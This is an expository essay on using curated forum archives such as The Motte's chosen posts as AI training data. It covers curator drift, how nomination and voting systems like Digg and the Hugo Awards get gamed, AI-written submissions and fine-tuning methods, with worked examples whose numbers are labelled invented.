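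An article on a narrow topic can still be an excellent example of writing, so the choice of topics might not matter much if reviewers checked all articles equally well. TCO rated the reviews of 30 articles from 2011 on how seriously the reviewers discussed the content, as opposed to the prose and formatting. In 12 (40%), they discussed the content barely or not at all. Popular articles tended to get more thorough reviews, but the relationship was weak.

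TCO's most striking example is "Waddesdon Road railway station", about a small rural station on a line that had closed 75 years earlier. The article reached featured status within six weeks of its creation. More than half of it was about the railway rather than the station, and its main sources were books by hobbyists, mostly self-published as far as TCO could tell. One reviewer's entire verdict was "I love these obscure stations", though another examined the prose closely.

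These ratings are one editor's opinion, and TCO, who was campaigning for change, picked the station as a problem case. Still, they suggest that a developer should read the reviews before relying on the label. An article whose reviewers argued about its sources and coverage is a safer example than one that passed because a few people liked it. Wikipedia keeps these discussions, and a forum that wants its archive to be useful for training could do the same.

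## How standards and moderators' taste change

Wikipedia's editors write down their criteria, so anyone can look up which standard an article had to meet in 2006, but a forum's standards can change without an announcement.

An archive's contents can change for at least four reasons:

- **A new curator** takes over and prefers different posts.
- **The same curator's taste shifts**, perhaps after years of reading nominations.
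- **Members come and go**, and the newcomers write differently.
- **The topics of the day change**, so members write about a pandemic one year and a war the next.

A developer needs to know whether the curator's taste has changed or members are writing about different things. If the curator has started to enjoy sarcasm, the developer may want to leave out recent posts. If members write more about war because there is a war, the curator's standard may not have changed, in which case there is no reason to discard anything.

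### The Motte's three homes

The Motte's community started on r/slatestarcodex, a subreddit for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. It then moved to its own subreddit, r/TheMotte, and in 2022 to its own website. In the list of chosen posts by author, naraburns groups the posts by these three places. The groups may not reflect three different tastes, because nobody has shown that the moderators' taste changed, and other things changed with the moves.

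One change was in what members could say. Reagle's *Community fission* quotes the site's owner, Zorba, explaining that Reddit had become "increasingly hostile" and had removed a comment about the meaning of different kinds of parentheses. If the archive has more posts on touchy subjects after 2022, that may be because Reddit could no longer delete them.

The membership changed as well. In the part of the list that runs alphabetically to gemmaem, 19 people have at least 20 selections each, counting Dean's two usernames as one person. Only six of them have selections from all three homes. For example, barnabycajones has 60, all from the r/slatestarcodex years. Some of the others may have changed their usernames instead of leaving. *The Motte and the future*, a member's post from just after the move to the website, mentions worries about where new members would come from.

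Individual members also change their minds. One member found that two of their own winning posts on Taiwan and China, written five years apart, reached opposite conclusions. The community could have chosen both under the same standard.

The record-keeping also changed. The earliest reports had no consistent format, and two or three users sometimes shared a single selection. A developer comparing 2018 with 2026 could mistake the change in record-keeping for a change in how many people the curator liked.

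The best evidence about this family of communities comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025). An anonymous reader collected about 1.8 million comments from Slate Star Codex and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, and applied the same measures to every year since 2013. Comments per post peaked in April 2016, then fell, and were lower still when the new blog opened in 2021. Toxicity, as scored by an existing model, declined throughout the old blog's run and started rising on the new one.

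No curator picked these comments, so the changes are in what people wrote. The reviewer, a regular commenter, hadn't noticed any decline and was extremely surprised by the data, which is a reason not to rely on members' memories of how a forum used to be. The measures also have flaws, such as the reviewer's search for sensitive words beginning with "trans", which also counted "transport".

### How members change over time

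In *No Country for Old Members* (2013), Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, West and colleagues studied how members' language changes. According to a lexicographer's summary, *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, they used every post from two beer discussion sites, each more than ten years old and with several thousand contributors. They tracked which expressions were common on each site over time and which ones each member used. On one site, for example, people describing a beer's smell could write either "aroma" or "S".

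New members gradually learned the site's language, then for a while invented expressions and quickly adopted other people's. About a third of the way through their time on the site, they typically stopped adapting, though the site's language kept changing.

Members stopped adapting about a third of the way through their time in the community, whether they stayed for one year or ten. The turning point therefore can't depend only on experience, and the researchers could use early changes in a member's language to predict how long that member would stay. Nemo (2013), writing on a mailing list for Wikipedia researchers, quotes their conclusion that users generally "die 'linguistically old'", whether they post a little or a lot.

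This pattern may not hold for people who use many forums. *All Who Wander* (2015) measured how improbable a member's post was under a language model built from that month's posts in the same community, using the average −log p penalty from pretraining. People who belonged to several communities didn't move away from each community's language over time. When the measure included common content words, they kept getting closer to it, and those who later left matched it more closely than those who stayed.

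Both studies are about vocabulary, but a curator's taste could also change with experience. McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, analysed more than 15 million reviews from five product-rating sites. A model in which each reviewer's taste developed with experience predicted ratings better than models in which the whole community changed together. A curator who has read thousands of nominations may likewise have developed tastes that newer members don't share. But judging a product is quite different from judging an argument, so this result is only a reason to check whether curators' tastes change in this way.

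*To Act or React* (2019) measured changes in subreddits' topics separately from changes in their active members. It found that topics generally changed a lot from month to month, regardless of the subreddit's age.

### How rules change

Changes to a forum's written rules are easier to date than changes to its other standards. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) used archived web pages to track the rules of 5,225 subreddits from 2018 to 2023. On average, a set of rules lasted 378 days before any part of it changed. At that rate, a forum would have had seven or eight sets of rules in the time The Motte has kept its archive, although many of the changes would be small.

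In *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026) studied 2,281 subreddits from 2011 to 2023, separating changes within old communities from differences between old and new ones. Existing subreddits moved to a heavier type of regulation 1,160 times and to a lighter one 796 times. New subreddits also started with more rules over time. From 2011 to 2013, 37% to 51% of each year's new subreddits started with hardly any, but this later became much less common. A developer who combines archives from several forums could therefore see standards rise over the years even if no individual forum changed.

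Relative to how common they were, rules about harassment and off-topic posts changed least often, and rules about enforcement changed most often. This is encouraging, since basic civility is closer to what a developer wants to teach than the procedure for appealing a ban. In 2,691 cases, at least half of a subreddit's mix of rule types changed between one snapshot and the next. But a language model sorted the rules into types, and it agreed with the human majority only 67% of the time, so some of these changes may just be new wording.

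### How consistent moderators are

A curator whose taste hasn't changed will still make some different choices when judging the same posts a second time. To detect a change in taste, a developer has to know how much the choices would differ without one.

Moderators often disagree with one another. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation decisions from 24 mostly political subreddits and found that about one in seven belonged to a disputed case, in which one moderator approved a post and another removed it. Nearly half of the disputed decisions were in cases that involved a bot. The true rate of disagreement is probably higher, because a dispute shows up only if a second moderator looks at the post.

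Researchers often measure agreement with *kappa*, which corrects for chance. If two people agree on a share a of cases and would agree on a share e by luck,

kappa = (a − e) / (1 − e)

In *PerspectiveMod*, Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025) asked five moderation experts which of 225 comments needed a moderator to step in. Their kappa was 0.055, where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts came from different backgrounds, including a civic platform, r/ChangeMyView and universities, so a team that works together would probably agree more. Still, replacing one expert with another could change an archive considerably.

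There is less evidence on how often people agree with their own earlier judgments, and none of it concerns curators. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored how subjective 250 texts were and later scored them again. The correlation between first and second scores was only 0.58 for one annotator and 0.42 for the other. The correlation between the two annotators' scores was 0.68 in the second round, much higher than in the first. They may have moved towards a common standard and away from their own earlier ones.

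How consistently people repeat their own judgements depends heavily on the type of judgement. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, then repeat the work between five weeks and ten months later. Agreement between the two attempts (kappa) was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels. People who rated how similar two texts were in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were much more consistent, and no repeated rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. Choosing a forum's best posts seems closer to labelling the segments of a myth, since both rely heavily on interpretation.

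### Testing for drift

The most direct test is to ask today's curator to judge old posts without knowing that they are old.

1. Divide the archive at dates when something is known to have changed, such as the curator, the site or the rules.
2. From each period, draw 100 chosen posts and 100 unchosen ones from the same threads.
3. Remove the dates, usernames, scores and any sign of selection, then shuffle all the posts together. Keep the comment that each post replies to.
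4. Tell today's curator that about half of the posts won, and ask which ones they would choose. Ask several outsiders to do the same.
5. For each period, calculate how often their answers match the original choices.

Suppose the results are as follows, with invented numbers:

| Period | Chosen posts the curator accepts | Unchosen posts the curator accepts | Curator's agreement | Outsiders' agreement |
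|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 65% | 66% |
| Recent | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80% | 67% |

Chosen posts make up half of each sample, so chance agreement is 50%, and the curator's kappa is 0.3 for the old posts and 0.6 for the recent ones. The recent posts are the baseline. If today's curator made those choices, the 20% disagreement on the recent posts is mostly ordinary inconsistency, and only the extra 15 points of disagreement on the old posts suggest drift.

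The outsiders agree with the old choices about as often as with the recent ones, so the old choices probably weren't careless. If the outsiders' agreement had fallen too, it could have meant that the old curator chose more haphazardly, or that the old posts are hard to appreciate without remembering the events they discuss.

The curator also accepts more of the old unchosen posts than of the recent unchosen ones. This suggests different preferences, because a curator who had only become stricter would reject more old winners but wouldn't accept more of the posts that lost. To find out whether this came from a new curator or a shift in one person's taste, the developer could give the former curator the same test. If the former curator still agrees with their old choices and today's curator doesn't, the replacement is the more likely explanation.

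The 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because its standard error is about 4 points with 200 posts per period. With 50 posts per period, the standard error would be about 9 points and the result would be inconclusive.

Removing the date doesn't always hide a post's age, since a post about lockdowns is obviously from around 2020. Raters can guess each post's year, and the developer can check whether the result holds for posts whose year the raters got wrong. The curator should also mark any posts they remember.

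The loss of many old posts is a harder problem. *Community Norms in the Spotlight* (Hebert, Kopp and Cohen, 2026) reports that a labelled dataset of 1,394 Reddit discussions from 2021 had shrunk to 183 by November 2025. If people are more likely to delete their angriest posts, the surviving posts will make old discussions look calmer than they were.

A forum can avoid some of these problems if a curator saves 50 nominations this month and judges them again each year, without looking at the earlier answers. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes a study with a similar design, in which the same people labelled the same texts before and after a long stretch of annotation work.

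### Did the posts get longer, or did the curator start to prefer long posts?

The re-rating test measures whether taste changed, but not how much the change in taste contributed to a change in the archive. For a trait like length, a developer can estimate that contribution from the candidate pool.

On a hypothetical forum, long posts average 1,000 words and short posts average 200. In both periods, the forum receives 3,000 posts a month, and 40 of them get into the archive.

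| | Long posts in the pool | Short posts in the pool | Long posts chosen | Short posts chosen | Average length of chosen posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old period | 1,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 20 | 600 words |
| New period | 1,500 | 1,500 | 30 | 10 | 800 words |

The chosen posts have become 200 words longer on average. In the old period, a long post was twice as likely to be chosen as a short one (2% versus 1%). In the new period, it is three times as likely (2% versus 0.67%). So members are writing more long posts, and long posts also have a greater advantage over short ones in being chosen.

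Applying the old preference to the new pool separates the two effects. With equal numbers of long and short posts and a two-to-one preference for long ones, two thirds of the chosen posts would be long, and the chosen posts would average 733 words. The change in supply therefore accounts for 133 of the 200 extra words, and the change in taste accounts for the other 67.

The split depends somewhat on which change is applied first. Applying the new preference to the old pool gives an average of 680 words, which attributes 80 words of the increase to taste and 120 to supply. A common solution is to average the results from the two orders, which gives about 127 words for supply and 73 for taste. Most of the increase would have happened even if taste had not changed.

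"Taste" here includes the taste of the readers who nominate posts. With records of the nominations, the developer could do the same calculation separately for the readers and the curator. The calculation assumes that long posts didn't get better relative to short ones. If they did, a curator with a constant standard would choose more of them, which would look like a change of taste. The re-rating test can help rule that out.

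In *Evolution of Reddit*, Singer, Flöck and colleagues (2014) studied almost 60 million submissions over five years, analyzing what users submitted separately from what got attention. They concluded that Reddit increasingly focused on its own users' images and text instead of links to other sites.

### A cheaper check

If the curator has no time to re-rate hundreds of posts, a developer can train a classifier to separate chosen from unchosen posts in one period and test it on another. It is important to do this in both directions. Suppose that the classifiers have these accuracies on posts they haven't seen:

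| | Tested on old posts | Tested on new posts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on old posts | 72% | 62% |
| Trained on new posts | 63% | 71% |

Each classifier does well on posts from its own period but scores about nine points lower on posts from the other, so what predicts selection has changed. If the classifier trained on new posts had also scored only 62% on them, the new choices would just be harder to predict.

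A classifier trained on a curator's older picks can also do worse on newer ones because the topics have changed, even if the curator's taste hasn't. For example, a classifier trained in 2020 may learn that posts with the word "vaccine" tend to be chosen, which won't help it predict picks in 2026. The developer can reduce this problem by removing topic words or comparing only posts on subjects that appear in both periods. Good accuracy on newer picks doesn't prove that taste has stayed the same either, because a classifier with 72% accuracy misses much of what the curator cares about, and taste may have changed in ways it can't detect.

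### What to do about drift

Suppose an archive has gained 50 posts a month for eight years, for a total of 4,800.

**Using only recent posts** is the simplest remedy. Keeping the last two years leaves 1,200 posts, all chosen under roughly the current standard. The developer loses three quarters of the examples, and the rest more heavily reflect current members and recent news. This makes the most sense after an abrupt change, such as a new curator with very different preferences.

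**Weighting by date** keeps every post but counts older ones less. With a half-life of h years,

weight = 2^(−age / h)

If h is two years, a six-year-old post counts an eighth as much as a new one. The 4,800 posts then provide about as much precision as 3,000 equally weighted ones. This weighting works well if standards change gradually. But if a new curator took over three years ago, the last post before the change and the first one after it get almost the same weight.

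**Labelling the period** means tagging each training example with its period, such as "r/TheMotte" or "website", and asking the trained model to write in the latest style. The model can learn what the periods have in common from the whole archive. But it may also associate a tag with that period's topics, and a short period may have too few examples for the model to learn from. The tags should follow real changes in the forum rather than calendar years, since a curator's choices don't usually change with the new year.

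**Keeping only posts that curators from several periods endorse** gives the most trustworthy examples. It also takes the most work, because one curator would need 160 hours to re-rate the whole archive at two minutes per post. In the earlier example, today's curator would reject 40% of the old winners. The remaining posts would probably be safe choices, with fewer on subjects that people have stopped caring about and fewer in a style that was ahead of its time.

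Labelling seems the best default, because it discards nothing and the developer can ignore the labels later. Re-rating is worthwhile for a few hundred posts that will strongly influence the model.

### When a change is an improvement

Drift can be an improvement. A community may have learned to recognize a misleading statistic or grown tired of rewarding confident predictions that turned out to be wrong. In that case, today's curator is right to reject the old posts, and a developer who gives them the same weight as new ones trains the model on mistakes the community has already corrected.

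One way to tell whether a new curator's taste is better or only different is to ask why they reject particular old winners, then show those reasons to the former curator or to outsiders who liked the posts. If the reason is that a post misquotes its source, most of them will probably change their minds. If they still prefer the old post, the new curator's taste may only be different.

Some reasons for rejecting a post make sense for a forum but are irrelevant to an assistant. A curator who has read the same argument many times may reject a clear explanation of it because every regular already knows it. Someone asking an assistant may never have heard the argument, so that explanation could be a better training example than the more original posts chosen instead.

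Neither moderators' seniority nor members' approval settles which standard is better. In Alipour and colleagues' data, when two human moderators disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. The researchers see this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues, but senior moderators could also be defending an older standard. Members' enthusiasm for a new standard may be temporary. Leibmann and colleagues found that comments about a subreddit's moderators became slightly more positive after they added a rule, but the effect disappeared after about six months.

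The developer also has to check whether the community's new standards still match the norms they set out to teach. If a forum's members gradually come to enjoy mocking their opponents, and the curator starts choosing posts that do it well, the newest posts are the wrong ones to train on, even if everyone there thinks the forum has improved.

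## How nomination systems are gamed

An archive can also change because people try to get posts into it. Some members study past winners and copy them. Others organize to promote posts that most of the community wouldn't have chosen.

### Advice on how to win

*So You Want to Win an AAQC This Year*, a 2026 guide by a member of The Motte, offers 15 tips for getting a post chosen. It advises writing for the people who nominate most often and calls fitting a post to their interests a "hack". It lists six kinds of post that regularly win, including expert explanations, timelines, posts about interesting places and personal stories. It also recommends bolding key phrases, adding breaks between sections and opening with a quip that the moderators can use as a tagline.

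Following this advice isn't cheating, since the moderators want members to learn from the winners and the guide's author openly hopes to get more posts of the kind they like to read. Some tips, such as cutting tangents and attacking the argument instead of the person making it, would improve a post for any reader. Others, such as choosing a frequent nominator's favourite subject, only improve the chance of winning. An assistant's users can't nominate anything, so a developer can ask whether a tip would still help them.

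According to the guide, AI text is often technically excellent but boring, and some incorrect grammar can make a post feel more informal. If enough members follow this advice, a model trained on the winning posts will learn to make deliberate grammatical mistakes.

### Does recognition make people write better?

If recognition teaches people to write better, members who chase it help fill the archive with good posts. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024), a study of Reddit, notes a lack of evidence that positive feedback improves individual users' behavior. Two other studies partly answer the question of whether it does.

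Wang and Diakopoulos looked at 117,701 New York Times commenters who received at least one Pick between 2007 and 2015. They compared these people's later comments with those of matched commenters who never received a Pick, scoring each comment by its predicted chance of being a Pick.

The median score rose from 0.353 for the comment just before a first Pick to 0.363 for the one just after it. By the sixth comment after the Pick, the improvement had disappeared. Scores in the comparison group fell slightly over the same stretch, so the Pick may have raised scores by a little more than that difference. But the rise was only about 7% of the gap between the median for Picks (0.47) and the median for other comments (0.33). After a second Pick, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

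The score also measures how much a comment resembles past Picks, so it can't distinguish a commenter who learned to argue better from one who learned to imitate Picks. The study is correlational, and moderators may have noticed something promising about the people they picked that the model didn't capture.

An experiment on Reddit gives better evidence of cause and effect. In *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, researchers anonymously gave Reddit's Gold Award to posts by 905 randomly selected users over two months. The recipients then wrote longer posts and posted more often, especially if they were new to the community. In a 2019 conference version, Burtch and colleagues reported that the award raised the probability of posting by 6.6% and made posts 95.3% longer on average.

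The recipients' new posts also became more similar to the posts that had won. *Peer Recognition Increases Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty* (2019), another early version, found this using three measures of text similarity.

The researchers gave the awards at random, so the winning posts were on average no better than the others, but people still copied their own winning posts. On a real forum, someone who wins partly by luck will probably also repeat whatever they did in the winning post. The researchers still considered the overall effect good for Reddit, because the newcomers who responded most already tend to write more original posts.

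Recognition therefore seems to make people write more, and write more like past winners, but there is little evidence that it improves their arguments. An archive may contain several versions of one successful post by the same author, which is another reason for developers to limit how many posts they include from each author.

### Organized voting at Digg

Digg was a popular site where users submitted links and voted to "digg" or "bury" them. In 2009, some conservative users founded a mailing list called the Digg Patriots to make the site more conservative. The list leaked in 2010, and Peterson's *Bury Until They Change Their Ways* uses nearly 13,000 of its emails to describe the group's methods.

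When a member spotted a new link that seemed liberal, they sent it to the list so the others could bury it. Members also voted for one another's submissions. Comments helped a link rise, so they tried not to comment on liberal links, even to disagree, and to bait liberals into commenting on conservative ones.

The Patriots also recruited "mutuals", users outside the group who exchanged votes with them. One email recommended having 90 to 100 mutuals who voted early. Members chose mutuals by how reliably they voted, not by their politics, and dropped the unreliable ones. One Patriot voted for 76,000 links in about 16 months and submitted over 1,600, a fifth of which reached the front page.

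PR Watch's *"Digg Patriots" Shut Out Liberal Content* reports that the investigation that exposed the Digg Patriots concluded that the group could bury over 90% of liberal users' content within one to three hours. That figure comes from the group's political opponents, so it may be too high. The Patriots saw themselves as an outnumbered minority who had to cooperate to be heard. Peterson points out that some people might see this as an ordinary get-out-the-vote campaign.

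Burying is particularly harmful to training data because it also affects the posts that weren't chosen. If a developer uses heavily down-voted posts as examples of bad writing, a group that buries its opponents' posts can teach a model that those opponents write badly. Slashdot's *Buried By The Brigade At Digg* reported that Digg planned to replace the bury button with one for reporting abuse. That would make it harder to suppress posts, but groups could still promote their own.

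### Slates at the Hugo Awards

The Hugo Awards are annual science fiction prizes. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention (Worldcon) nominate works to choose the finalists, then vote on the finalists to choose a winner. Until 2016, each member could nominate up to five works in a category, and the five works with the most nominations became finalists.

In 2015, two overlapping campaigns, the Sad Puppies and the Rabid Puppies, published lists of works, called slates, for their followers to nominate. *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs* (Quinn and Schneier, 2016) reports that works from the slates initially took all five places in seven of 17 categories, although the slate voters were a minority.

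A minority could choose all the finalists because other voters' tastes differed. Suppose 800 people nominate three works each and spread their 2,400 nominations over 20 good candidates. The average candidate gets 120, and the most popular might get 160. If 200 other people all nominate the same five works, each of those works gets 200, so a fifth of the voters fill all five finalist places.

The 2015 ballots for best novelette, a category for longer short stories, show the same pattern. About 29% of voters nominated more works from the slates than from elsewhere. Of the voters who preferred other works, only 24% nominated any of the five most popular of those works.

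In the final Hugo vote, members can choose "No Award" if they dislike the finalists. In 2015, No Award won five categories, as many as in at least the previous 50 years combined. This kept most slate-backed works from winning, but it couldn't restore the works that the slates had pushed off the ballot. Posts in a forum's archive don't get a second vote unless the community reviews its choices, as LessWrong does.

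The Motte is less vulnerable to slates, because the curator can reject a post however many people nominate it. But the curator relies heavily on the number of nominations, so a coordinated group could still get plausible posts selected.

### The "E Pluribus Hugo" count

Worldcon's members responded by adopting a new way to count nominations, E Pluribus Hugo (EPH), first used in 2017. Voters still nominate up to five works, but there are now six finalists. The Hugo Awards' *Understanding the Nominations Tallying* describes the procedure:

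1. Each voter has one point per category, which the count divides equally among the works they nominated.
2. The count adds up every work's points and finds the two works with the lowest totals.
3. Of those two, it eliminates the one with fewer nominations.
4. It divides each voter's point again among their remaining works, and repeats the process until six works are left.

If several works tie on both points and nominations, the count eliminates them together, unless that would leave too few finalists.

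Here is a smaller example with 12 voters, two nominations each and two finalists:

| Voters | What each voter nominates |
|---|---|
| Five slate voters | A and B |
| Three others | C and a work nobody else nominated |
| One other | A and C |
| Three others | Two works nobody else nominated |

Under the old rules, A and B would be the finalists, with six and five nominations to C's four. The slate would take both places with the support of only five of the 12 voters.

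Under EPH, each nomination starts out worth half a point:

| Work | Nominations | Points at the start | Points after the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Nine other works | 1 each | 0.5 each | Eliminated |

The nine works with one nomination each tie for last place, so they are all eliminated in the first round. Three of C's supporters now have only C left, so C receives their full points and rises from 2 to 3.5. Both of the slate voters' works remain, so their points stay divided. A and B now have the lowest totals, and B is eliminated because it has fewer nominations. The finalists are A and C.

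Under E Pluribus Hugo (EPH), the slate's works compete with each other, while people who liked different obscure books but the same popular one end up supporting the popular one together. In *Grokking E Pluribus Hugo*, kjn (2016) works through a larger example by hand, in which four similar ballots out of 15 would have won three of the four places under the old rules but win one of five under EPH (a tie adds the fifth finalist). A reader noted that this was partly luck, because two of the slate's works tied and were eliminated together.

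### What the count can't stop

EPH limits how many finalists a group can choose, but a large enough group will still get some. Quinn and Schneier tested it on real ballots from 2014 with an invented bloc whose members all voted identically. Under the old rules, the bloc could reliably take three of five places with 10.5% of the voters and all five with 19%. Under EPH, it needed 26% and 54%.

In a recount of the 2015 Hugo ballots using the EPH method, the slates lost one finalist in each of six categories and two in each of two others. Schneier (2016) concluded in *Analyzing EPH* that the method "cannot save the Hugos from slate voting" and that more people outside the slates would have to vote.

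The slate's organizer adapted to the new rules. According to File 770's *Will E Pluribus Hugo Survive Re-Ratification?* (2022), the Rabid Puppies' leader got 61 picks onto the ballot in 2016. In 2017 the slate had only 22 picks, mostly one per category. Sixteen had enough support to become finalists, but five were ineligible, leaving 11. So EPH probably reduced the problem greatly but didn't eliminate it.

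The method can also hurt people who happen to share supporters. LAcon V's *2026 Hugo Administrators' Report* (2026) gives an example from Best Fan Artist, a category with few voters. Alison Scott and España Sheriff are both active in British fandom, and the administrators believe their supporters overlapped naturally. In one round they had 12 nominations each, and Scott was eliminated with 5.00 points to Sheriff's 5.25. Sheriff then gained 2.58 points from Scott's voters and became the sixth finalist, while Scott finished 13th.

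A forum could adapt EPH by giving each member one point a month to divide among the posts they nominate. This would reduce the influence of the few people who nominate constantly, but it would also penalize diligent readers who find many good posts. The curator should therefore probably use the points as extra information and not as the final decision.

No counting method helps if one person can vote many times. In 2024, the Hugo administrators disqualified 377 of 3,813 votes in the final round, which uses a different count. Glasgow 2024 (2024), that year's Worldcon, explained that one run of voters had second names that differed only in the first letter, in alphabetical order, and another run had names that were translations of consecutive numbers. The administrators also received a report that someone had refunded the membership fees of people who voted as asked.

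If the administrators had not disqualified those votes, the finalist they supported would have won. The administrators found no sign that the finalist knew about the scheme. Glasgow 2024 distinguishes the scheme from a slate in its *2024 Hugo Administrators' Report* (2024). The rules allow slates because the voters are real people who have agreed to vote alike. Anyone creating fake voters at a Worldcon has to pay for their memberships, whereas accounts on most forums are free.

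### AI-written submissions

Someone who wants to win can now also have an AI model write the post. Forums have responded in different ways. r/ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI-generated comments. The EA Forum, a site about effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), allows AI-written posts but labels them, and authors can dispute the label. The Motte's moderators agreed that members should label AI-generated text but disagreed about whether this needed a new rule.

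In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, Gwern suggests that LessWrong require people to improve AI-written text before posting it, unless they are presenting it as a sample of AI writing, so that the result is worth reading and training on. This would be the most useful policy for a developer if people followed it, but a moderator usually can't tell how much editing someone did.

How well curators detect AI text is hard to measure, because the AI-written posts they miss pass as human-written. A forum could test its curator by mixing AI-written posts into a sample of old nominations. Suppose that 20 of a month's 200 nominations are AI-written, and the curator recognizes 12 of them but also wrongly suspects 9 of the 180 human-written ones. Then 9 of the 21 posts the curator suspects are human-written.

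If the curator rejects every suspected post, 8 of the 179 remaining nominations are AI-written, or about 4%, down from 10%. But people wrote 9 of the 21 rejected posts themselves. If those people tend to write in a tidy, formal way, the archive will lose that style too. Letting authors appeal, as the EA Forum does, would help.

Archives from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, can also include winning posts that members wrote or polished with AI assistants. A new assistant trained on these posts learns less about how people argue and more about how earlier assistants wrote. Members may then use it to write later winners. Even people who never write with AI may pick up its habits from reading its prose every day.

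AI-written winners still have some value, since a human reader thought they were better than other posts. They may also show which kinds of AI writing people find useful. But a developer who wants human writing should compare newer posts with those from before ChatGPT's release. This comparison is difficult at The Motte because it moved to its own site the same year ChatGPT was released.

### When people know that the archive trains AI

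Winning an award on The Motte currently brings a little prestige. If a major developer announced that it was training a chatbot on the winners, getting a post chosen could influence what the chatbot tells millions of people. Companies, political groups and governments would have a reason to care about a forum they had previously ignored.

When Digg relaunched, search-engine spammers immediately started posting there because links from Digg still improved a page's Google ranking, according to its chief executive, quoted by Slashdot. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts but still couldn't trust the site's votes, and Digg closed in 2026.

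According to File 770, the old Hugo Award rules had always allowed a group to take over the ballot, but for decades nobody outside the community thought it was worth it. A forum's record of honest nominations is therefore weak evidence that they will stay honest when more is at stake.

A small group could have a noticeable effect. Suppose it wins five of the 40 places that open in an archive each month. After two years it has 120 posts, which is 2.4% of an archive of 5,000. But if the developer, to avoid outdated standards, uses only posts from the last two years, the group's share is 12.5%.

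If developers set a cut-off date before contacting anybody and use only posts chosen before it, nobody can add posts in response to their plans. This is better than keeping the plans secret, because developers can still ask authors for permission. They need to watch for manipulation in any posts chosen after the cut-off.

### Warning signs

Published lists of winners contain little information about who nominated each post, so most checks for gaming require the forum's private records. A forum could run these checks itself and give the developer only the results, which would protect members' privacy.

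**Nominations from a few accounts.** If member i makes a share sᵢ of all nominations, the effective number of nominators is

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

If 50 members make four nominations each, the effective number of nominators is 50. If one member makes 80 of the 200 nominations and 40 others make three each, the effective number is only about 6, even though 41 people took part. A sudden fall is a reason to look at the most active accounts, but it may only mean that one enthusiastic reader had more time that month. The forum should also check whether several accounts keep nominating the same posts, since somebody with 20 fake accounts can make nominations look widely spread.

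**Mutual nomination.** The forum can compare how often two members nominate each other with how often it would happen by chance:

expected nominations = A's nominations × B's share of all nominated posts

Suppose Ann makes 20 nominations in a year, and Ben wrote 2% of the nominated posts. If Ann chose among those posts at random, she would nominate Ben's 0.4 times on average. If she nominated his posts eight times and he nominated hers eight times, they might be trading favours like Digg's mutuals.

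Ann might also nominate Ben's posts often just because they share an interest. If all 20 of her nominations are for economics posts, and Ben wrote 20% of the nominated posts on that subject, we would expect four of hers to be for his posts, so eight is much less surprising. The time between a post and its nomination is another clue, because friends who have agreed to help each other can nominate a long post before anyone could have read it.

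The developer can check for sudden convergence in form without private records. For each month, it calculates the average similarity between pairs of chosen posts, and does the same for unchosen posts from the same threads. TF-IDF, one measure used in the Reddit award experiment, compares texts by the words they share and gives more weight to rare words. If average similarity rises from 0.20 to 0.32 among chosen posts and from 0.20 to 0.22 among unchosen ones, the increase is 0.10 larger among chosen posts.

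Word similarity mostly reflects topics, so the developer should also track length, headings, bold phrases and common openings. If the winners become alike in these ways too, members may be copying earlier winners or using the same AI model, or the curator may have developed a preference. At The Motte, a developer could compare the months before and after the guide appeared to see whether bold phrases and section breaks became more common among winners than among other posts.

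## Turning an archive into a training signal

A developer who has checked an archive for selection effects, drift and gaming still has to decide how a model should learn from it. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the posts token by token, whereas putting a few of them in the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. Between these extremes, the developer can use the posts to build preference pairs, train a reward model, filter pretraining text or write a list of criteria. The small size of archives is the main constraint on all these methods.

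### How many examples an archive provides

An archive that adds 40 posts a month reaches 4,800 after ten years. The Motte already has about 4,960, but a developer can't use all of them. Limiting each author to 20 posts leaves about 3,925. If authors have deleted 15% of those, and 30% of the rest don't reply to a comment that still exists, about 2,300 remain. Setting aside 300 for testing leaves about 2,000 for training, each with the comment it answers.

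The 15% and 30% are guesses, but it seems likely that less than half of an archive will be usable as replies.

### Fine-tuning on the posts

For supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of a context x and a post y. The context is the comment that the post answers, plus any earlier comments needed to understand it, without usernames or scores. The training minimizes

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

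where yₜ is the post's t-th token, p is the probability that the model gives this token after reading the context and the post's earlier tokens, and Σ adds up the penalties for all the tokens in the post.

The sum leaves out the tokens in the context. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that omitting them improved performance significantly. This is especially important for an archive, because a good post often answers a rude one that the model shouldn't learn to write.

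The developer can also multiply each post's loss by a weight. An EA Forum member planned to do this with karma when fine-tuning GPT-J, an open language model, on writing about effective altruism. Forum posts above a karma threshold would make up 60% of the text, and posts with more karma would be more likely to be included.

The plan didn't specify how much more likely. If the weight is proportional to karma, a post with 200 karma counts ten times as much as one with 20, but if it is proportional to the logarithm of karma, the post counts only about 1.8 times as much. Weights proportional to karma also pass on herding effects, so a comment whose score rose by 25% because of one early up-vote would count 25% more in training.

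One respondent objected that people also upvote posts out of fear or to confirm their biases. Another suggested using the LessWrong books, since the community had chosen their contents as exemplary. The member wanted the model both to reflect how the community thinks and to think well, but karma is better evidence that a post reflects the community's thinking than that it shows good thinking.

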